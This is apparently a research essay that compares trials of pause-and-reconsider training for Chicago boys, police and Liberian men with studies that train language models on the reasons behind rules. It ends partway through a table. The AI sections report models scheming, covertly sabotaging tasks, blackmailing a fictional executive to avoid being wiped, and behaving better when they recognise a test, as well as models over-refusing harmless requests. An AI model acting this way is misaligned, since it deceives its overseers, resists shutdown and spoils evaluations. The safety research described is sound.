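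Researchers have run large randomized trials of training in pausing and reconsidering with teenage boys and police officers in Chicago and with men involved in crime in Liberia. The training might give people new automatic responses, or it might give them a habit of deliberating, in which only the pause is automatic. The trials provide much better evidence about arrests and violence than about which of the two people learned.

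### Getting the ball

The Chicago non-profit Youth Guidance runs a programme called Becoming a Man, in which a counsellor meets a group of about eight boys for an hour a week during the school day. In the opening activity, the boys form pairs. One holds a ball, and the other has 30 seconds to get it from him. Almost everyone tries to take it by force. Afterwards the counsellor points out that nobody asked for it. The boys who tried to get the ball tend to reply that their partner would have refused or thought less of them. The counsellor then asks the boys who held the ball what they would have done if asked, and they usually say they would have handed it over, because "it's just a stupid ball".

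The boys learn from this that they acted on a guess about someone else and could have checked it. In another session they act out a quarrel over $10 that one of them borrowed and never repaid, then discuss how it might have gone better. Counsellors don't tell the boys never to fight, since a boy who never fights back in a dangerous neighborhood may become an easy target. They report that most boys fight less, but some stand up to challenges more often.

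Sara Heller and her colleagues explain the reasoning behind this in their NBER paper. A boy may have learned to push back at once when someone on the street orders him around, and this may protect him there. If he reacts the same way to a teacher who tells him to sit down, he gets into trouble. The programme is meant to help him tell the two situations apart, so it could work without making him gentler everywhere.

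### Fewer arrests while the programme lasted

Heller and colleagues tested a one-year version with 2,740 boys in 18 schools, starting in 2009, and a two-year version with 2,064 boys in nine schools, starting in 2013. They offered places at random, and about half of the boys with an offer came to at least one session. Boys who chose to attend probably differed in other ways from those who didn't, so the researchers compared all the boys who had an offer with all those who had none, then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on those who attended. For example, if the offer lowers arrests by 5 per 100 boys and half of the boys attend, arrests among those who attend must have fallen by 10 per 100, assuming that the offer did nothing for the rest.

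In the 2009 trial, total arrests among participants fell by 28% and violent-crime arrests by 45%. In the second year of the 2013 trial, they fell by 35% and 50%. Some of these estimates are imprecise, but both falls are statistically significant when the trials are combined. Arrests for disorderly conduct and for disobeying an officer, which should depend most on how politely the boys treated police, did not change. This suggests that the falls were not simply due to better manners towards officers.

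The effect on arrests in the 2009 trial did not last beyond the programme. If the boys had acquired a habit of pausing, one would expect it to keep them out of fights for at least a while after the sessions stopped. (The paper does not report later arrests for the 2013 trial.) Participants in the 2009 trial were later 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to graduate from high school, though the result is not statistically significant for every way of counting graduates. This gain doesn't require a lasting change in how a boy reacts to provocation, because better grades and attendance in one year make the next year easier.

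Staff at Chicago's juvenile detention centre ran a related programme, in which youths attended group sessions twice a day and wrote a "thinking report" after misbehaving. Participants were 13 percentage points less likely to be back in detention two months after their release, and 16 points less likely after 18 months. Most of the gap appeared early and it did not close later, so the programme seems to have done more than delay their return. The centre had also introduced rewards for good behaviour and hired better-educated staff. The rewards stopped when a youth left, so they are unlikely to explain the difference after release, but the trial cannot separate the effect of the sessions from that of the other reforms.

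### Weaker results in later trials

The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) adds two trials of Becoming a Man, for a total of 9,804 boys. In one, which also began in 2013, the researchers separately assigned boys to intensive maths tutoring. They compared all boys offered Becoming a Man with all boys not offered it, and both groups included boys with tutoring. The other trial covered boys who entered the study in 2014, and its results come from only the first of their two years.

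| Trial | Boys | Violent-crime and other arrests | School engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,740 | Fell | Improved |
| 2013 | 2,064 | Fell | Improved by the second year |
| 2013, with tutoring | 2,633 | No benefit, possibly more arrests | No benefit, possibly worse |
| 2014, first year only | 2,367 | Mostly lower, but could be chance | Possibly worse |

With all four trials combined, participation lowered violent-crime arrests by 19% to 37%, depending on when the researchers measured the effect. Only the 37% estimate is statistically significant. The programme probably still reduces violence on average, but by less than the earlier trials suggested, and it may have no effect at some schools.

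The two trials that began in 2013 used the same two-year curriculum but had almost opposite results. The University of Chicago Crime Lab found that neither the boys' backgrounds nor how well counsellors delivered the sessions explained the difference. The schools in the tutoring trial were in areas with less crime and may have been better organised. Boys there might have had less need to pause and reconsider, or the comparison group might have received more help from the school, but the researchers had not been able to confirm either explanation.

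Growth may also have weakened the programme. Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Challenges to Social Impact*, compared the effect in each year with the number of boys taking part across Chicago. In the years with the most participants, the average effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, though it was also compatible with no decline. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that good counsellors are scarce. As far as they know, pay did not rise much as Youth Guidance hired more counsellors, who have to adapt the sessions to each group in ways a manual cannot fully cover. However, their crude measures of counsellor quality did not change much.

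### An extra second

Heller and colleagues tested whether Becoming a Man slows boys down by provoking 490 boys from the 2013 trial. An assistant gave each boy $10 and said that he was playing with another student from his school. Over a walkie-talkie, the boy heard that this student was taking $6 of his money. The assistant then asked how much he wanted to take from the other student's new $10, and discreetly timed his answer. The researchers invented the other student because the school district worried that boys who took each other's money might quarrel about it later.

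Without the programme, boys like the participants took an average of 1.1 seconds to answer. Participation raised this by about 80%, to roughly two seconds. The participants did not take less money. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that they will think longer but does not predict that they will forgive more. The result also makes it less likely that the programme works by making boys generally kinder.

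Some of the boys had to wait 30 seconds before answering. During the wait, they did a word puzzle, rated how selfish the other student had been, or circled words such as "rude" that described their feelings. The programme's effect on answer times was about half as large among these boys. Heller and colleagues think this is because the wait made all of them pause and reconsider, as programme participants do unprompted. But any boy can make up his mind in 30 seconds, so the difference would probably have shrunk even if the wait didn't make them reconsider.

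They also estimated how much of the fall in arrests the slower answers could explain. Across all versions of the game, the programme raised the logarithm of answer time by 0.33. Among boys without the programme, each one-unit increase in that logarithm was associated with 0.17 fewer arrests. Multiplying the two gives about 0.06 fewer arrests per boy, a third of the programme's total effect of 0.17, though the true share could be anything from none to all. The calculation also assumes that answering slowly keeps boys out of trouble, but cautious boys may both answer slowly and avoid fights for some other reason.

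Other evidence is less favourable. In a survey of boys from the two trials that began in 2013, the University of Chicago Crime Lab found no significant effect on answers to questions about automatic behaviour. The boys may judge their own reactions poorly, so this is not a strong objection. A bigger problem is that nobody played the money game with boys from the tutoring trial, where arrests did not fall. If those boys had slowed down just as much, slowing down would probably not be what reduced arrests in the other schools.

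The boys also played the game while the two-year programme was still under way, so the results can't show whether the boys kept pausing after it ended. The results also can't show what the boys were thinking about during the extra second.

### Police officers and the glint in the alley

A training programme for Chicago police was more specific about what to think during a pause. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) gives the example of an officer who meets a large man shouting in a dark alley and sees something glint in the man's hand. The officer may conclude that it is a weapon and draw his own, but it might be a phone or a bottle. In another example, a teenager throws a bottle into the street and runs when an officer shouts. He may be guilty of something worse than littering, or he may be frightened.

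The training consisted of four four-hour sessions. Officers learned to recognize situations likely to put them under stress and the errors people tend to make in those situations, such as assuming the worst or taking someone's behaviour personally. They practised separating what they had seen from what they had inferred, and looking for facts that would prove them wrong. Trainers encouraged them to keep asking, "What else could I be missing?" When signs of stress prompt this question, it resembles an if-then plan in which the response is to think.

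Dube and colleagues randomly assigned 2,070 officers to receive the training or not. Four months later, the officers answered survey questions, read scenarios and completed simulator exercises. The trained officers considered more possible motives for a person's behavior, remembered more facts that contradicted their first impression and were more likely to change their response as a scene developed. But they knew they were being assessed, so they may have reconsidered more carefully than they would on patrol.

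Department records suggest that the training also changed what officers did on patrol. Over those four months, trained officers used non-lethal force 23% less than the others and made 23% fewer discretionary arrests, meaning arrests for offences such as disorderly conduct that the officer could have handled another way. Arrests of Black people fell by 11% and arrests of other people did not change, though the training did not focus on race. The trained officers made as many traffic stops and recovered as many guns as before, judging by an overall index of activity, and they took fewer days off for injuries. They therefore don't seem to have achieved these results by avoiding confrontations or taking greater risks. Lethal force was too rare to study, with 20 incidents in the whole sample over a year.

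The effects seem to have weakened within a year, but it is unclear when. The effect on force was statistically significant only in the first four months. The effect on discretionary arrests was still significant in months five to eight, but not once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and it was not significant in months nine to twelve. None of these later estimates differs significantly from the estimate for the first four months, so the effects could have faded quickly or lasted all year.

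Because the researchers assigned officers at random, the training must have caused both the better performance in the assessment and the fall in the use of force, unless these differences arose by chance. But the better performance may not have caused the fall in the use of force. Officers may have used less force because they thought of more explanations, or because they had learned to expect their own anger and stay calm.

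### Therapy and cash in Liberia

The programme in Liberia involved far more practice. Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Behavior Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over 10 Years*, followed 999 men in Monrovia, the capital, who were 25 years old on average and had been involved in theft, drug dealing or violence. Half of the experiment tested an eight-week course of therapy. Groups of 20 men met with two facilitators three times a week, for four hours each time. On other days, the facilitators visited the men at home or at work. Most of the facilitators had been through an earlier version of the programme.

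The men learned to control their impulses, plan ahead and deal with anger and threats. They rehearsed these skills in role plays, then practised them in real situations, with tasks that became harder over time. Facilitators also encouraged them to see themselves and behave as ordinary members of society rather than criminals or outcasts.

A public draw decided who received therapy. After the therapy ended, a surprise draw among all the men decided who received $200 in cash, about three months' income for them. The losers of this second draw got $10. Some men therefore received both therapy and the $200, some only one, and some neither. The table shows how far, in standard deviations, each therapy group fell below the group that received neither on an index of antisocial behavior. The index covers hostile attitudes and violent and criminal acts such as stealing, fighting and selling drugs.

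| | 1 month | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Therapy and cash | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Cash alone had only a small effect after ten years, which may be due to chance. The ten-year result for therapy with cash holds up well under different analyses. The result for therapy alone narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and depends more on the analysis used. Nearly all of the benefit came from the quarter of men who were most violent and criminal at the start. In that group the index fell by 0.71 standard deviations with therapy and 0.82 with therapy and cash, while the other men hardly changed.

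Few of the 30 researchers who answered a survey before the results came in had expected this. Almost all thought that therapy alone would have no effect after ten years. Many of the men had no fixed address, but the team still interviewed 93% of those known to be alive.

All of this evidence is self-reported, because Liberia has no usable crime records. Men who have spent eight weeks learning to see themselves as law-abiding may be less willing to admit to a robbery. This reluctance might be weaker after ten years than after one month, but it could persist if the men still see themselves as law-abiding.

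### Whether the cash bought time to practise

After one year, therapy seemed to have kept its effect only among men who had also received cash. Some men started small trading businesses with the money and earned more for a month or so, but most of the businesses failed within the year, often because of theft or because the authorities seized the goods. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the cash gave the men a few more months to practise what they had learned, and that this made the new behaviour last.

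The suggestion fits what is known about practice. A man who sells shoes in the months after therapy can often practise staying calm with difficult customers, while a man who has to steal to eat soon returns to his old responses. Cash without therapy had little long-term effect, so the money seems to have helped mainly by supporting what the men had learned in therapy.

However, the researchers randomly varied who received cash, not how much the men practised. The cash may have worked by keeping men away from criminal friends, or by letting them buy decent clothes and look like the people they were trying to become. It may also have made them grateful to the people who later interviewed them. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers could give some men several more months of weekly exercises without cash, and others cash without exercises.

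The ten-year results also weaken the case. By then the groups with and without cash differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. If men without cash had lost their new habits in the first year for lack of practice, it would be odd for the habits to return by themselves years later. It seems more likely that the one-year results underestimated the effect of therapy alone, or that the ten-year results overestimated it. The differences between the three dates could be chance, so the data can't show which.

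### New responses or a habit of deliberating

Boys who received the training in Chicago took as much money as other boys from the student who had provoked them, but needed longer to decide. This looks more like a habit of deliberating than a new automatic response, such as letting an insult pass, which should have led them to take less money and decide quickly. But a boy might also hesitate because a new automatic response competes with an old one, and a boy in the middle of the two-year programme might have deliberately recalled what his counsellor had told him the week before.

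New automatic responses are more plausible in Liberia, where men practised the same behavior for weeks in increasingly difficult situations. The police training falls in between. On every shift, officers can ask themselves what they might be missing, so they have many chances to make the question a habit. If the effects really did fade over the year, most officers probably had not formed that habit.

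A second task would help to distinguish these possibilities, as long as researchers measured both the pause and the quality of the decision. A police simulator would suit this well. Several months after the training, officers could go through scenes in which the glint is sometimes a gun and sometimes a phone. In half of the scenes they would also have to remember a licence plate. Compared with untrained officers, they should behave differently depending on what they had learned:

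| What the officer has acquired | Pause during the second task | Decision during the second task |
|---|---|---|
| New automatic response | Little or none | As good as without the task |
| Habit of deliberating | Still there | Worse than without the task |
| A lesson to remember on purpose | Often missing | Worse than without the task |

Some of the scenes would have to include a real gun, because otherwise an officer who had only learned to hold back would appear to have excellent judgment. It would also help if the officers did not know the exercise was related to their training, since someone who expects a test of pausing will pause deliberately. In the money game, the boys did not know anyone was timing them, but they had no second task while they decided, so their slower answers can't show whether pausing took effort.

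### Identity and incentives

A person can also stop fighting or stealing without learning to pause. He may come to see himself as someone who doesn't do such things, or he may have more to lose. The kinds of crime that fell are some evidence about whether this happened.

A pause should help most with fights, which start quickly, and less with drug dealing or burglary, which people usually plan. In Chicago, violent-crime arrests fell while arrests for property and drug crimes hardly changed across the four trials, as one would expect if the boys had learned to pause. In Liberia, the men also seem to have robbed less and sold fewer drugs, though Blattman and colleagues treat the results for particular crimes as exploratory. A change of identity would explain these declines better than pausing would, because a man who no longer thinks of himself as a criminal wouldn't plan a robbery.

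Money does not explain the Liberian results well, since the grants did not raise the men's incomes for long and did little without therapy. Other incentives could matter more in Chicago. A boy who sees a counsellor every week may behave well to avoid disappointing the counsellor, which would explain why the effect on arrests ended with the sessions. In the 2009 trial, Heller and colleagues found little sign that having an adult to talk to at school accounted for the results. But fewer than half the boys answered the survey, and it asked only one question about this.

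The Liberian programme combined lessons on anger and identity, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Researchers could separate them by giving some men only the anger sessions and others only the identity sessions. If pausing matters most, the anger sessions should reduce fights but have little effect on drug dealing, whereas if identity matters most, the identity sessions should reduce both.

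## Language models trained on the reasons behind rules

Developers can train one copy of a language model on examples of good behaviour and another on the same behaviour with reasons attached, then give both copies the same test. Nobody can run a comparable test on a man in Monrovia, because he cannot be returned to the state he was in before therapy and given only half of the lessons.

Results so far suggest that training on reasons often works better than training on correct answers alone. It is much less clear whether a model trained this way still has to write out its reasons to behave well.

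### How training changes a model

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It does this using billions of numbers called weights. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a prompt and an answer they approve of, and adjust the weights to make that answer more probable. They measure how far the model is from producing it with a quantity called the loss:

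L = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]

Here p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the i-th token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 20% adds 1.61 to the loss, and one with 50% adds 0.69. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next example.

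Training makes every token in the example more probable, so a one-line refusal mostly makes the model more likely to refuse. When 300 words of reasons come before the refusal, most of the tokens belong to the reasons, and training makes those more probable too.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an approved answer. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a grader, often another language model, scores them. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable.

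A language model's weights stay fixed after training. Developers can still put a rule in the prompt, where the model reads it each time. If the rule isn't in the prompt, the model can follow it only if training has changed the weights to produce that behavior.

### Deliberative alignment step by step

Melody Guan and her colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024. A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, tends to respond more safely when its prompt contains safety policies. But long policies make every answer slower and more expensive, and the model may overlook the passage that matters. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe how the method tries to do without the policies in the prompt:

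1. Developers collect harmful and harmless requests and sort them into categories, such as self-harm or privacy. Each category has its own policy.
2. They give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant policy. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
3. They delete the policy and keep the request, the reasoning and the answer.
4. A grader scores these examples, and the developers discard the bad ones.
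5. They fine-tune a model on the rest. It now sees only the request but has to produce reasoning that depends on the missing policy.
6. They often add a round of reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards safe answers.

Suppose someone asks how to get into an ex-partner's email. A model given the policy might write that it is not allowed to help people break into accounts but can explain how to protect their own, and then answer accordingly. After fine-tuning, it should write something similar without being given the policy.

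This training aims to make deliberation a habit. The model should recall the specification without being told to, but it still works out in writing what the specification requires. If the training also produces automatic rule-following, this will show only when the model cannot write anything before it answers.

Pathmanathan and Huang used the method to train small models on reasoning supplied by larger ones. When a trained model gave a harmful answer, they had it answer the same request eight times. For many of these requests, more than half of the answers were safe. The harmful answers often contained reasoning too, so writing out reasoning was not enough to make an answer safe.

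They also found that the model's internal state was closer to the untrained model's when it gave a harmful answer than when it gave a safe one. Choosing the least similar of eight answers reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests. They conclude that the old behaviour survives the training. If so, the model is like a person who still has an impulse but has learned to overrule it. However, the training mainly taught these models to refuse, so their other answers might resemble the untrained model's just because the training changed them less.

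### Fewer covert actions

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) summarises a study in which Bronson Schoen and colleagues used deliberative alignment to try to reduce covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging a task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, on a narrow set of situations with a specification that ruled out covert and deceptive actions. They then gave the models 26 tests quite different from the training situations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

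In some of the remaining cases, the models acted covertly without mentioning the specification, so the habit of recalling it was apparently not triggered. In others, they discussed the specification and broke it anyway. After further training on tasks such as coding, o4-mini's rate rose slightly, to 0.8%, and it began to treat the principles a little more like suggestions.

The models may also have behaved better because they recognised the tests. The researchers showed that o3 acts covertly less often when its reasoning mentions being tested, and such mentions rose with training from 2.3% to 4.5% of its runs. Remarks this rare can't explain a fall of more than 12 percentage points, but a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. A similar doubt applies to Mayhew and Murphy's ethics students, who were more honest than others only when their reports weren't anonymous.

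### Correct actions and the reasons for them

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In one version, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe it. In one run, the model wrote that using the affair might count as blackmail, then concluded that its goal required doing so.

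Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour away. They think it arose because Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no examples of the model using tools. In a situation unlike that training, the model may fall back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AI. The model also misbehaved more often when the test gave it a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

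The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

| Training examples | Amount | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Correct actions in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Correct actions with fuller ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
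| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | | 19% |

Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists a temptation closely resembling the one in the tests, but this helped little. They then had the model produce new examples under extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training, much as deliberative alignment deletes the policy. The assistant resisted in the new examples too, but it wrote more about its ethical reasons. Training on the best set reduced misaligned actions to about 3%.

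The reasons probably made the difference, but the two sets also differed in other ways. A published example from the first set also contains a brief reason, that sabotage would compromise the assistant's integrity, so the comparison is between brief and full reasoning. The best instructions also told the assistant to be open and to leave final decisions to humans. In one resulting example, the assistant plans to object to an unfair test through proper channels. Training on such examples may have taught the model a better course of action as well as better reasons.

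The advice examples, in which a user has the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, are more surprising. One user, responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity, asks whether automated defences should be able to act more widely without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure and explains what the user's team should consider, such as why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Training on three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the tests. The model practised advising other people and then behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself, whereas DeKeyser's language learners had trouble using a rule in a direction they had not practised.

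The quality of the advice mattered a lot. As a last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, misaligned actions fell only to 19%, even though the model that wrote the first drafts was told to follow the constitution and presumably gave reasons too. So the conversations didn't work just because they contained reasons or were about dilemmas.

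Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, and the copy trained on advice did better overall than the copies trained on imitations of the tests. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned from the advice how to pass three particular tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included imitations of the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations very unlike the tests.

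### Documents and stories about good behaviour

The same researchers also trained models on text that isn't conversation at all. Claude wrote a large collection of invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution. The researchers added fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. (These figures are for blackmail alone and for a different starting model, so they are not comparable with the 22% in the table.)

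Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. None of the stories was written to be about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think the stories helped partly because they can include a character's reasons for acting. They concede that any stories about kind AIs might have worked as well, and nobody has yet compared their stories with ones that show the same actions without the thoughts behind them.

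A model could learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this by comparing models trained on different collections of documents. The models that recalled more facts about the constitution also answered open-ended questions about values better and blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but the collections differed in size, and a larger collection might improve both recall and behaviour without one causing the other.

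The models also gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what the models themselves believe, and this difference was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. The models resemble the Japanese children who could state American norms without coming to feel them, though a model's description of its own beliefs is weak evidence of what governs its behaviour.

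The improvements lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, and the models improved further during it. But that round rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was an easier test of whether they would last than the coding and other tasks that slightly weakened the effects of o4-mini's training.

### Whether the model still needs to write its reasons

In the experiments with correct actions and advice, Kutasov and colleagues switched off extended thinking, a mode in which Claude writes out private reasoning before it answers. The reasons in their training examples are explanations that the user can read. The model trained on advice still deliberates in a published answer to the Kyle test. It goes through five options, from blackmail to simply complying, and rejects four of them at length before it accepts the shutdown.

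The study therefore doesn't isolate what the model does without reasoning. Training on reasons may have changed the model's initial tendency, or it may have taught the model to write a careful analysis that leads to a better action. The researchers could distinguish these possibilities by making the model choose an action before it writes anything else.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, tested the effect of removing the reasoning from training examples. They told a model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, recorded its reasoning and refusal, and then deleted the instruction. They trained one copy of the model on these examples and another on the same refusals without the reasoning. They also trained both copies on harmless requests with full reasoning.

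Each score below is the average of four percentages: the rates of harmful answers on three tests and the rate of refusals of harmless requests. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Before training | Trained with reasoning | Trained without reasoning in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 43.7 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.2 | 29.6 | 27.0 |

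Without the reasoning, the first model lost all of its improvement and the second lost nearly three quarters. The third, which is much smaller, did slightly better without it. Lee and colleagues suspect the change confused the larger models because these models had to reason about harmless requests but not harmful ones. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

The experiment also changed two things at once. A copy trained on refusals without reasoning misses the reasons during training, and it also tends to answer without reasoning afterward. Either could be why it does worse. To find out which, Lee and colleagues would have to train a copy with the reasoning and then make it answer immediately. If that copy still did better than the one trained on bare refusals, training on the reasoning would have changed its immediate answers.

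### Outcomes that are predictable before any reasoning

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied how much a model's written reasoning affects whether it refuses a request. They gave thousands of harmful and harmless requests to four open-weight models, each with about 7 to 20 billion parameters.

They first recorded each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning and trained a simple classifier to predict from it whether the model would refuse. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen refused request higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the classifier reached 0.84 to 0.95. The first word itself was almost useless for prediction. The useful information was in the model's internal state and appeared mostly at the end of the prompt, just before the model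 began to write.

Next, they cut the reasoning off after its first 20% and had the model produce eight final answers from that point. They measured how much these answers varied with 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that were refusals. This is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when all or none are. The average was below 0.2 in all four models; for comparison, a refusal rate of 95% would give 0.19. So by that point, whether the model refused usually no longer depended on what it wrote next.

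They also compared answers with reasoning switched on and off. Depending on the model and the kind of request, 70% to 97% of requests kept their usual outcome. Where reasoning changed the outcome, three of the models mostly became more willing to help with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth refused more of both. Reasoning didn't make the models better at telling the two apart.

The reasoning sometimes appears to swing from one conclusion to another, for example from refusing to helping. Ri and colleagues found such swings in 15% to 34% of the texts they examined. They then generated final answers from just before and just after each swing, and found that 71% to 92% of the swings made no detectable difference to the answer.

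This is good evidence that the models often settle on an outcome early, but not that their reasoning never matters. Up to 30% of requests changed their usual outcome, and many of the others may have been so clear that more thought shouldn't have changed it. Reasoning can also affect an outcome that is predictable in advance, so the experiment with the reasoning switched off is more persuasive than the prediction. But that experiment covers only refusals by fairly small models, and there may be more to work out in a dilemma like the one with Kyle.

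### Justification afterwards or a principle already absorbed

Ri and colleagues think the written reasoning largely justifies a decision the model has already reached, much as Haidt thinks people's moral reasoning does. On this view, the refusal comes from something other than the principles in the text, perhaps earlier training on refusals without stated reasons or an alarming word in the request.

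But a model that had thoroughly absorbed a principle would produce the same results. Its weights would already favour the answer the principle requires, so the outcome would be predictable at the first token, and switching off the reasoning would make little difference. The written reasoning would still be post hoc on that occasion, like the explanations Rickard's participants gave once they remembered their answers. The two readings differ only on where the early answer came from.

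Comparing a model before and after training would help to separate them. Researchers could take a model that has not yet learned to reason from a specification and record its answers with reasoning switched off. They would then train one copy on answers that include the specification's reasons and another on the same answers without the reasons, and repeat the test. The test should include requests where an alarming word suggests refusing but the principle supports answering, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

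| | Answers without reasoning, after training on reasons |
|---|---|
| The reasoning only justifies the answer | Much as before, or no better than in the copy trained without reasons |
| The model has absorbed the principle | Closer to the specification than in the other copy, including on new kinds of request |

Testing the model at several points during training would also help. If the model absorbs a principle by reasoning from it, the answers it gives after reasoning should improve first, and its immediate answers should catch up later.

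Ri and colleagues made part of this comparison by measuring how predictable the outcome was at the first token before and after several kinds of safety training. The outcome stayed about as predictable when a model had learned from its own reasoning, but became less predictable when it had learned from another model's reasoning, with AUROC falling by 0.11 on average. Neither kind of training consistently made the written reasoning more influential.

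The fall is evidence against the simple view that training on reasons steadily builds principles into the first reaction. But all the models had already had some training, so the earlier measurement was not a true baseline. Predictability also shows only that an outcome is settled early, not whether it is what the specification requires. Ri and colleagues do not determine when in training the early signal arises.

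If written reasoning seldom changes a model's answer, but removing it from the training examples makes a model much less safe, then the reasons may shape the model mainly during training, which would favour absorption. So far, this argument combines results from different models and tests, and Lee's copies trained without reasoning may also have refused or complied without reasoning when tested.

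The two groups also disagree about how well Lee's method works. Both applied it to the model Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues found that the model then wrongly refused 1.2% of harmless requests, up from 0.4%. Ri and colleagues used different requests and found a rise from 6% to about 45%. Their requests were probably harder to tell from harmful ones. If so, the model had learned a rule that was too broad, like the trainee who sends every DC-10 to the short runway. A model trained on reasons may therefore still absorb the wrong principle.

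### Training the procedure rather than the rule

Some developers want a model to apply principles it has not seen before, such as those of a particular hospital or school. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, train a model to do this. The principles stay in the prompt. The model drafts an answer, checks it against them, decides whether to revise it, and writes a final version.

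The model first learns this procedure from examples, most of them written by a larger model. Each example comes with 8 to 15 principles chosen at random from a pool of 125, so learning any single principle is of little use. Reinforcement learning then rewards revisions that improve on the draft and penalises drafts that are worse than what the untrained model would have written. Without that penalty, the model could earn rewards by writing a bad draft and then repairing it.

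Bell and colleagues tested five models on principles that had not appeared in training. A language model acting as judge compared their answers with those of untrained models given the same principles in their prompts. It rated the trained models' answers better in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, depending on the model. The trained models still won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons when the untrained ones were told to criticise and revise their drafts. The advantage was smaller for professional principles from finance, where one model did no better than its untrained version. Human raters broadly agreed with the judge, though they favoured the trained models slightly less often.

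Among these studies, this is the clearest case of a habit of deliberating. The trained models criticise their drafts without being asked, and they revise them more than 90% of the time. Such a high rate could mean that they revise merely out of routine, but when both the trained and the untrained model revised, the judge still preferred the trained model's answer. For two of the five models, though, the difference could be chance. Bell and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that the final answers don't depend on the written criticism.

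Their models don't need to absorb the principles, because they can read them every time. OpenAI wants its models to go further. In October 2026 it reorganised its specification, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

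*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new specification. The new specification also drops most of the old rules about style. A model can follow a style rule by copying examples, but nobody can write examples for every situation that calls for judgment. To find out whether the new methods work, OpenAI would have to test its models in situations that neither the specification nor the training examples describe. In some of those tests, the models should have to act before they can write any reasoning.

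## What the cases share and whether they carry over to language models

The human studies differ in what people learned, how long they practised, who corrected them and what they stood to lose. The first table compares how people learned in eleven of these cases, and the second shows the outcomes.

| What people learned | Practice | Feedback | Likeness of training to later use | Motive against it |
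|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet arithmetic | 72 repetitions per problem | Learners could check by counting | Identical | None |
| Bat-and-ball problems | Three explanations | Immediate | Same structure, new numbers | None |
| An if-then plan | Often only making the plan | Varies | Plan names the situation | Varies |
| A daily act, such as drinking water | Once a day for 12 weeks | Obvious whether they did it | Identical | Weak |
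| Strategies against prejudice | One session, then on their own | Little | Loose | An old habit |
| Moral philosophy | A career | Little | Loose | Cost and inconvenience |
| Reasons to eat less meat | One 50-minute talk | None | Loose | Taste |
| Ethics for financial advisers | Study for an exam, then years at work | Complaints, often late | Moderate | Money |
| Pausing (Chicago boys) | An hour a week for one or two years | Counsellor and group | Moderate | Reputation on the street |
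| Questioning first impressions (police) | Four four-hour sessions | Trainers | Close | Fear of being hurt |
| Self-control (men in Monrovia) | Twelve hours a week for eight weeks | Facilitators, also between sessions | Close | Income from crime |

| What people learned | What researchers measured | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
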